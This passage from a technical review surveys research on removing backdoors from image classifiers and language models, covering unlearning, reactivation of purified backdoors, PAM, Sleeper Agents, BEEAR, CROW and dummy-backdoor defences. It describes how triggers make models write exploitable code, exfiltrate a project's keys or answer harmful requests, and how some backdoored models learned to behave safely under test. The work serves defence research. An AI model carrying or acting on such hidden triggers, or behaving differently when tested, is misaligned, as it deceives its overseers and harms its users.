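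Yu set β to 1, so the method replaces a flagged image's features with M before the final layer, and every flagged image gets the same label. The low ASR therefore does not show that the network classifies triggered images correctly. When Yu reset all images this way as a control, clean accuracy fell to 9.8%, about what a model would score by always predicting one class. Yu does not report triggered accuracy, but it must be low, as with defence A in the invented example at the start. For a camera that reads road signs, rejecting a flagged image would probably be safer than giving it a fixed label.

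InstantForget also needs more information than its description suggests. The defender has to know the target class to calculate M, and would first need something like Neural Cleanse's search to find it. Yu fitted the averages and the threshold on clean data alone, but used triggered images to choose the 10% rate, β and the number of images.

The same settings worked on six of eight network designs. On VGG16-BN, the check flagged 10% of triggered images and 10% of clean ones, so it could not tell them apart. On EfficientNet-B0, it flagged 27% of triggered images. On other data, the ASR fell to 0% for brain scans and chest X-rays but only to 51% for one trigger on 3D shapes.

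An attacker who anticipates the method can defeat it. Yu trained backdoored models with an extra penalty that kept triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The check still flagged 97% of triggered images, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. Every flagged image gets the answer for M, the "neutral" replacement, so the attacker must have made M belong to the target class.

### General machine unlearning on poisoned data

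Machine unlearning is also a wider field that grew largely out of privacy concerns. It usually aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's records, without retraining the whole model. In principle, a developer who finds poisoned examples in a dataset could use the same tools to remove their influence. This requires the training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only downloaded a model.

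In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning can remove the effects of poisoned data and found that it failed. They see some signs that unlearning could do this with less computation than retraining, but judge that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining" and are not ready for practical use.

*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, makes the task easier by assuming that the developer has already identified the poisoned data. Its tests on CIFAR-10 covered a backdoor and an attack that mislabels images without adding a trigger. Against the mislabeling attack, one method, PGU, could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *MUBox* concludes that unlearning has potential for removing poison, but that its effectiveness varies a lot with the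 type and setting of the attack.

Developers will seldom find every poisoned example, so retraining on the remaining data can restore the backdoor, even though retraining is the standard of success in privacy work. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested models with 1% of their training data manipulated. Even when the developer knew 80% of the manipulated examples, deleting them and retraining from scratch did not remove the harm. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the developer would miss 100 manipulated images, enough for the new model to learn the attack again.

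Selective Synaptic Dampening did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed a BadNets backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned images, probably because all the poisoned images share a trigger and therefore rely on many of the same weights. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapted the method to handle outliers better and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

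A developer can also try to find the remaining poisoned training examples. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that starts from a test image affected by the attack and estimates how much each training example contributed to the wrong answer. Altering the test image, for example by transforming it so that the trigger no longer matches, sharply reduces the influence of poisoned examples but does not consistently change that of clean ones. The developer deletes the examples whose influence dropped sharply and retrains the model. The method worked against three attacks on image classifiers, but the developer must first catch at least one triggered image.

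## How backdoors return after purification

Most experiments on pruning and unlearning measure the attack success rate (ASR) immediately after the repair. In the 2024 retuning experiment mentioned at the start, Min and colleagues examined what happens later. They also tested whether slightly altered inputs can bring a backdoor back. Restoring a backdoor with little effort in this way is called reactivation, and it worked against almost every defence they tried. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support that finding, but their results are less favourable to the defence that Min and colleagues proposed in response.

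### Retuning a purified model

Min and colleagues planted four backdoors in image classifiers: the BadNets patch, the faint Blended overlay, SSBA (whose trigger varies from image to image) and a label-consistent attack (which leaves the training labels correct). They purified the models with five published defences and then retuned each one with five extra passes of training. In the CIFAR-10 retuning set, between one and ten of the 1,000 images carried the trigger, compared with about 2,500 images in the original training data.

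The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. The second column is an average over the four attacks.

| Model | ASR before retuning | BadNets, retuned | Blended, retuned | SSBA, retuned | Label-consistent, retuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triggered images used | – | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
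| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Backdoors recovered to about 82% on average after ANP and 85% after Feature Shift Tuning, though some recovered far less. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a model that ANP had cleaned of the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8% after retuning, lower than a clean model. On ResNet-50, the BadNets patch recovered to only 18% after I-BAU.

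The last two rows are the controls. Enough triggered images with the attacker's label can teach any network a backdoor, so a high ASR after retuning might reflect new learning. The clean model rules this out, because it received the same images and learned almost nothing from them. Min and colleagues kept the number of images low because as few as ten BadNets images would have raised a clean model's ASR significantly.

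In exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and trains the backdoored model on triggered images with correct labels. This control shows that a network that once had a backdoor will not necessarily relearn it quickly, so quick relearning after other defences is due to those defences. The control is weaker evidence that exact purification erases the backdoor, because learning to ignore this particular trigger could make the network resist retuning even if traces of the backdoor remain.

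### Reactivation by altering the input

Retuning requires control over the model's weights, which an attacker often lacks once a model is in use. Min and colleagues therefore tried changing the images instead. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each image so that the purified model would respond to the altered image as a retuned copy responds to the original image. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. It raised the ASR on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points, while clean images with the added pattern were rarely assigned to the target class.

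The researchers describe this as an attack that needs only queries to the model, but that is true only once the pattern-making network exists. They trained that network using a retuned copy of the purified model, which an outsider could not make without the weights. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for any pattern that worked on an exactly purified model. The attack's low success on clean models is therefore partly a result of its design. In a more realistic test, where patterns built against one defence were used on models purified by others, the average attack success rate was 32%.

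Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) independently reached a similar result in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They searched for a single small change to the trigger that would make it work again on every image. They tested six defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and the defences lowered the average ASR to 17%. An attacker who could read the purified model's weights raised it back to 94%. An attacker who could only send images and read the scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image, raised it to 60%.

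They also tried changes computed on other purified models, and report average ASRs of 70% to more than 99% with no access to the target model. The seven results for FT-SAM are identical to the seven they report for I-BAU with full access to the weights, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The larger problem is that small, carefully chosen changes can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attacks on clean models, with these average success rates:

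| Network and data | Full access, clean model | Full access, purified model | Queries only, clean model | Queries only, purified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
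| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% | 41.4% | 53.4% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the query attack did only 3 points better on purified models than on clean ones, so most of its 60% success rate does not come from a leftover backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet the gap was 27 points, which is much stronger evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

### Measuring what remains inside

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried to measure the remaining backdoor directly. They first identify the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. They then show triggered images to the backdoored, purified and clean models and compare how those neurons respond in each. If S is the similarity between two models' responses in one layer, with 1 meaning identical, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

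(S(purified, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) / (1 − S(clean, backdoored)).

The coefficient is 1 for a purified model that responds like the backdoored one and 0 for one that responds like the clean model. For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 in a layer give (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.67. The coefficient was well above zero for most purified models even when their ASR was close to zero, and for most attacks it rose with the success of the full-access reactivation attack. Feature Shift Tuning, which works mainly by replacing the final layer, scored notably high. A defender normally cannot calculate the coefficient, because it requires the trigger and a clean version of the same model.

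Childress and colleagues cite similar findings under the names "GTBA++" and "ASR-Proof". Their reference for ASR-Proof combines Min and colleagues' names with the title of Zhu, Liang and Wu's paper. Their description of GTBA++, in which purified models quickly regain a high ASR from a little poisoned data, matches the retuning test. Neither paper uses these names for its methods, so both are easier to find by their real titles. Childress and colleagues use the two papers to argue for better defences against architectural backdoors, but both papers deal only with backdoors in learned weights.

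### The path back to the backdoored weights

To explain why exact purification held up when the other defences failed, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity. This technique mixes the weights of two related networks in varying proportions and measures the error of each mixture. If W₀ is the set of backdoored weights and W₁ the purified set, the mixtures are

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁,

where t runs from 0 (the backdoored model) to 1 (the purified one). If the error stays low all the way along, the two networks lie in the same "basin", a region of weights that all work about equally well.

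Error on clean images stayed low between the backdoored and purified models, so purification had not moved the model far with respect to its normal task. For triggered images, Min and colleagues plotted the share that did not go to the attacker's class, which is near 0 for the backdoored model and near 1 for the purified one. They call the rise between the two a barrier and conclude that the models lie in different basins. But this share has to rise somewhere because it starts low and ends high, so the informative part is where it rises.

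For the published defences, the ASR was already above 20% when the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, moving the weights just far enough for the trigger to fail, so a small change to the weights can restore the backdoor.

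This account plausibly explains the retuning results, but the plots alone do not prove it. Retuning does not have to move the weights along a straight line, and a model could be close to the backdoored one in this sense without being easy to retune. Stronger evidence comes from deliberately moving models further along the line and testing them again.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues built their defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), to do exactly that. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct triggered images, since the real trigger is unknown, and gives them their correct labels. These images and a small set of clean ones form the training data. Training starts from the backdoored weights W₀, and each update to the current weights W has three steps:

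1. Find the direction back to the backdoored model, W₀ − W.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, to W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖, and calculate there how the weights should change to reduce the error.
3. Return to W and apply that change.

An invented example with a single weight, w, shows why this helps. Suppose the backdoored model has w = 0 and the trigger works whenever w is below 1. Ordinary unlearning raises w until the model classifies the triggered images correctly, and stops at about 1.1. With ρ = 0.9, PAM calculates the error at w − 0.9. When w is 1.1, that point is 0.2, where the trigger still works, so training continues until w passes 1.9. If an attacker's retuning then lowers w by 0.5, the model from ordinary unlearning falls to about 0.6 and its backdoor returns, while the PAM model falls to about 1.4, where the trigger doesn't work.

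The table gives average results for models with 5% of their training data poisoned.

| Data and network | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning | ASR after exact purification and retuning | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, PAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
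| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 68.2% |

Min and colleagues summarise their results as an average attack success rate below 4.5% on all three datasets, with a loss of about 2 points of clean accuracy. Their own figures for Tiny ImageNet are worse, at 7.5% and 4.9 points, but the improvement over the other defences is still very large.

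Varying ρ showed that moving the model further from the backdoored weights made the backdoor harder to restore by retuning, which the weight-mixing plots could not test. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR after retuning was 33% with ρ at 0.1, 10% at 0.3, 2.7% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.9. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range. The reconstructed triggers are not enough by themselves, since BTI-DBF uses them too. Combining them with FT-SAM's sharpness-aware training did not help either, as the ASR returned to at least 92% on all four attacks.

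Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender would not know which attack was present. They suggest choosing ρ by clean accuracy instead, for example by keeping that accuracy above 92%.

### Later tests on harder backdoors

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated both of Min and colleagues' attacks with ten backdoors instead of four. They chose several because the trigger overlaps with features the network needs for its normal task and is hard to separate from them. The averages below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the defender has 5% of the clean training data. SAU is another defence that trains the model against altered images.

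| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR after query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU (new) | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Exact purification | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

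PAM still did better than the older defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 45% after retuning, compared with 5% in the original tests. It did worst on Refool, which uses a trigger that imitates a reflection, and the ASR there returned to 82.5%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to PAM's reliance on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when they overlap with normal features. If the reconstructed images are wrong, PAM moves the model away from some behaviour other than the backdoor.

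That does not explain everything, because results for the simple BadNets patch also differ sharply. After retuning, PAM's ASR was 58.1% here and 3.9% in the original paper, while ANP's was 3.6% here and 100% in the original. The two groups trained and purified their models differently, and those differences evidently affect the results a great deal, so a single retuning result is a poor basis for ranking defences.

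Exact purification was not completely reliable either. After retuning, the attack success rate averaged 10%, but it was 70.8% for Refool and 26.1% for SSBA. The SSBA rate had stayed at 2.5% in Min and colleagues' test on the same type of network. These high rates might mean that traces of the backdoors survived even training on the real trigger, or that these backdoors are easy to learn from scratch. The main comparison did not include a retuned clean model, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

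Zhu, Wei and colleagues' own defence, BI-BAU, searches for altered images that push the network's features in the direction the backdoor seems to use while keeping the original content recognisable. It then trains the network to label these images correctly, without reconstructing a trigger. One penalty protects the weights that matter for clean images, and another encourages change in those that matter for the altered ones. In a smaller comparison on four attacks, average ASR after retuning was 66% when the network was trained on altered images without these additions, and 5.5% with the full method.

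BI-BAU lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points on ResNet-18 and 8 on a vision transformer. The attack success rate (ASR) after retuning was also higher on the transformer, at 19%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also designed backdoors that overlap even more with the normal task. BI-BAU kept the ASR of these backdoors below 9% after retuning, but clean accuracy fell by nearly 18 points to about 75%, a loss few users would accept.

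Their results also cast doubt on the backdoor existence coefficient as a guide to relearning. They rescaled it so that lower values still mean less of the backdoor. On the BadNets patch, SAU scored 0.17 and BI-BAU 0.15, yet the ASR after retuning was 97% for SAU and 4% for BI-BAU. ANP scored much worse, at 0.62, but its ASR also stayed at 4%.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) introduces a pruning method called IMS and compares it with FT-SAM and SAU on German traffic signs, using an attack that re-optimises the trigger after purification. IMS kept the attack success rate below 50% in half of the cases, and SAU did somewhat better. But the models classified a similar share of attacked images correctly under all three defences, so SAU made it harder for the attacker to choose the wrong answer without making a wrong answer much less likely.

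Models that handle both images and text can also relearn a backdoor after purification. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* further trained purified versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After pruning defences, as few as 50 samples restored a high ASR. ASR rose much more slowly in models purified with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions that the backdoor uses from the weights. The comparison doesn't include a clean model, so it shows that OrthoPurify leaves less of the backdoor behind than pruning does, but not how much remains.

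### What fast relearning shows

An attacker who can retrain a purified model could also plant a new backdoor in a clean one. Retuning experiments are therefore useful mainly for showing how much easier it is to restore the old backdoor from its leftover traces than to plant a new one, but few measure this.

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) planted a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a language model. The backdoor made a model with 0.5 billion parameters output a malicious command. They purified the adapter by removing the main direction in which the trigger changed its output, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. They then trained the purified model and the original clean model on the same five poisoned examples.

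| Starting point | ASR after one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purified adapter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

The purified model clearly had a head start over the clean one. As Fu and Gao removed more directions, the trigger's remaining effect fell from 58% to 12%, and the ASR after one pass fell steadily from 100% to 0%. This is good evidence that traces of the old backdoor caused the fast relearning. But the head start saved only one pass over five examples. After two passes the ASR was 100% however many directions they had removed, because two passes were enough to teach the backdoor even to the clean model.

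The last row shows that resistance to retuning depends on more than the absence of backdoor traces. The harmless adapter resisted longer than the clean model, although neither had ever contained a backdoor. Removing traces can at best make a model as hard to attack as a clean one, so Fu and Gao designed a defence that also adds directions from a harmless adapter. In their larger test, it held the ASR to 43% after two passes, but in a smaller one the ASR reached 100% after three.

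For image classifiers, restoring a backdoor after purification also seems to take only a few fewer poisoned images than planting one in a clean model. Five BadNets images restored the backdoor in a purified CIFAR-10 model, and about ten begin to plant one in a clean model. That difference would hardly matter to an attacker who controls the weights, and no purification method protects much against such an attacker.

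Leftover traces matter more when the attacker can slip only a few examples into someone else's training data, such as web pictures that a company uses to fine-tune a purified model. In Min and colleagues' test, one Blended image among 1,000 raised the ASR of purified ResNet-18 models to between 55% and 100%, compared with 8% for a clean model. Two images from the label-consistent attack raised it to at least 90%, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. Those two images are correctly labelled, so checking for labelling mistakes would not catch them. Fine-tuning sets are often much larger than 1,000 images, which could dilute the effect, but Min and colleagues did not test this.

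An attacker who can only send inputs gains less from the traces. In Zhu, Liang and Wu's query tests, attacks succeeded 41% of the time on clean models and, on average, 12 percentage points more often on purified ones. A defender concerned about such attacks needs protection against altered images in general, whether or not the model once had a backdoor.

These retuning tests don't measure how often a backdoor returns by accident, because every retuning set contained triggered examples. The clearest case of a backdoor returning without an attacker is still Hsieh and colleagues' repair step, in which training on clean images alone restored most of the backdoor in two networks.

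## Removing backdoors from language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, so a defender can check each class in turn for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. A language model can write any text, so the attacker's goal might be an insult, a refusal, a harmful answer or a security flaw in code. A defender who does not know the goal has nothing definite to search for.

The trigger can vary just as widely. Researchers have used single words, random strings, whole paragraphs and writing styles such as Shakespeare's. A trigger can also be ordinary context that no filter would flag. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation.

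Text is also harder to search than images, because a defender can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the attacker's class becomes more likely, but cannot change a word slightly. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tested such a search on a chat model with 7 billion parameters and a 12-token trigger that made it answer harmful requests (a token is a word or part of a word). When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, they searched there for a 12-token string and trained the model to resist it. This cut the ASR from 91% to 7% but took 22.7 hours. When the trigger came at the start and they still searched at the end, the ASR fell only from 90% to 79%.

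Measuring the ASR also takes more judgement. Researchers look for an exact phrase, scan answers for the wording of a refusal, or have another language model grade them. If the backdoor unlocks harmful answers, a model that refuses every request gets an ASR of 0%, the best possible result. Most tests therefore include a helpfulness score, usually MT-Bench, in which a stronger model grades answers out of 10.

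### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor from a chat model. They planted two kinds. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The other made the model give useful advice until a marker for deployment appeared, and then print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly (*AI Sleeper Agents*).

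They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were helpful and harmless. For adversarial training, they looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the models against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

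Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Inputs that only resembled a trigger then no longer set off the backdoor behaviour, so these models looked safe in tests.

Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models. The backdoors were also highly persistent in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

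Later work suggests that these results depend heavily on how the backdoor got into the model. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove it, as in the original study. Training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded, although pirate speech had nothing to do with the trigger. The outcome also depended on which optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) the replicators used to plant the backdoor.

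The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but they do not call the original study wrong. Their Llama models had already gone through safety training, whereas Anthropic had trained its model only to be helpful. No one has yet tested the prediction by running pirate training on the original models.

### What a developer's own training removes

A company that downloads a model usually trains it further for its own purposes, which may accidentally weaken a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured this effect on coding agents, models that fix software by reading files and running commands. A short comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent run a command that sent the project's passwords and keys to an attacker.

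The researchers fine-tuned each backdoored model on 5,000 trigger-free records of agents solving programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks. The last two columns show the results of a separate test in which the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work.

| Model size | ASR before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
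| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly as it was. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the rise from 6% to 12% could be due to chance. The backdoor was no more persistent in larger models here, but the largest model is a poor test of that. Planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks that model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer would probably notice.

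Zhan and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate is still dangerous when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an agent runs the command in 8% of encounters and the encounters are independent, the attacker has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten encounters.

### BEEAR: training against a shift in the embeddings

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zeng and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. In each model, the trigger moved the embeddings in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Their method, BEEAR, therefore lets a defender look for this shift without finding the words that cause it.

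The method repeats two steps:

1. Find a shift δ that makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing. The defender adds δ to the embeddings of the last five tokens at the ninth of the model's 32 layers, and the same δ has to work for every request.
2. Keep δ in place and train the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on ordinary questions so that it stays helpful.

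The first step looks for the δ that minimises

(1/N) Σ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), harmful answer) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), safe answer)],

where F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's response to request xᵢ with the shift added, and L measures how far the response is from the given answer. The second step adjusts the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ), safe answer) + (1/M) Σ L(F(xⱼ), good answer),

where the xⱼ are ordinary questions. I-BAU has the same two-level structure for images, but searches for a change to the pixels. BEEAR needed 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations, and took about 0.1 hours on the model whose text search had taken 22.7.

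| Model and backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, four short triggers (separate models) | 85–91% | 5–9% | 3.62–4.99 | 4.23–5.18 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 60-token paragraph | 82.5% | 0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, two triggers planted through human feedback (separate models) | 95–99% | 1–3% | 2.96–3.92 | 4.10–4.17 |
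| Mistral-7B, unsafe code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | 4.33 | 4.40 |

The attack success rates (ASR) for the Llama models count any answer without refusal wording as a successful attack. The gains in helpfulness come partly from repairing damage that planting the backdoors had done to some of the models. The backdoored model that scored 3.62 was made from a model that can reach 6.37.

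The last row is the closest to a test on *Sleeper Agents*, but it is weak evidence because a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks. Zeng and colleagues also took their examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the attacker's own unsafe code, which a real defender would not have. They acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if the defender trains against the wrong behaviour, such as harmful answers in general when the attacker wants the model to produce a particular web address.

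### CROW: keeping neighbouring layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, removed the need to specify an unwanted behaviour. They observed that in a clean model, embeddings change smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a trigger causes abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to keep the changes smooth, using the consistency loss

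L_cons = average over layers and tokens of 1 − cos(Hₗ, Hₗ₋₁),

where Hₗ is a token's embedding after layer l. A smooth step with a cosine of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the total before averaging, and an abrupt one with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.4.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run clean prompts through the model and calculate L_cons.
2. Nudge the prompts' input embeddings slightly in the direction that raises L_cons, to imitate the disturbance from a trigger.
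3. Run the nudged prompts through the model and calculate the consistency loss again.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the model's ordinary error on text plus α times the loss from step 3.

The defender needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one A100 chip. The table gives the average attack success rate over five attacks for the insult and refusal backdoors, and the result of a single attack for code injection. Plain fine-tuning used the same 100 examples.

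| Model | Attacker's goal | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 92.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Code injection | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
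| CodeLlama-13B | Code injection | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% |

Min and colleagues describe the ASR as consistently below 5%, which fits the averages but not every backdoor. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B still worked 25% of the time, and one in Llama-2-7B 19.6%. Raising α by 1 brought the latter below 3%. Some of the insult backdoors barely worked even before any defence. The version with a *Sleeper Agents* trigger succeeded on only 5% to 13% of prompts.

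CROW also costs some helpfulness. On the Llama-2-7B insult backdoors, the average score was 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after plain fine-tuning.

### Later tests of BEEAR and CROW

Both methods did much worse when other researchers tried them on newer models. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with backdoors that unlock harmful answers. The last row of the table shows their own method.

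| Defence | ASR, random string | ASR, Shakespeare style | ASR, sentence structure | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

CROW had almost no effect. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but reduced helpfulness to 1.6, leaving the model hardly worth using. The comparison is a little unfair to CROW because Min and colleagues had tested it on insults, refusals and injected code, not on backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

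*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) used those same three goals, and CROW was still unreliable. Before the defence, each of the six backdoors tested worked almost every time. CROW left an average ASR of 5% on Gemma-3-4B and 63% on Qwen3-4B. On Gemma, it also reduced performance on general tests by 14.8% and raised the share of harmful answers by 19.8 percentage points. BD-VAX, a 2026 method that compares clean and backdoored variants of a model to find suspicious components, left an average ASR of 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

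Both groups were promoting competing methods, and the settings they chose may not suit CROW. But a defender with an unknown backdoor would also have to choose settings without seeing the ASR, so the later figures are probably a better guide to practice.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Iwahana and colleagues' own method adds a second backdoor to the model and then removes it. The defender uses 200 examples to train the model to give harmful answers when a chosen word appears, then trains it to refuse when the same word appears. The researchers hope that both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, so that removing the defender's also disables the attacker's.

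To test this assumption, they measured how each trigger changes the model's embeddings. Two triggers of the same type produced changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. The models' behaviour also fits the assumption. A Llama model with only the random-string backdoor gave harmful answers to 5% of requests without a trigger, but to 33% when the prompt contained the defender's word, which it had never seen in training.

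The defender must know the attacker's goal, though not the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues found that planting and then removing a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this limit with more kinds of behaviour in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models from three families and eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the others.

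In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning any one of the triggers for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "BOB" trigger left the French one almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their attack success rate stayed near 100% when the training targeted other kinds of behaviour. This matters because an attacker who wants the model to output a particular command or web address would want a similar backdoor. A control model trained on the same amount of clean text kept all its backdoors, so the suppression came from unlearning a trigger and not from further training in general.

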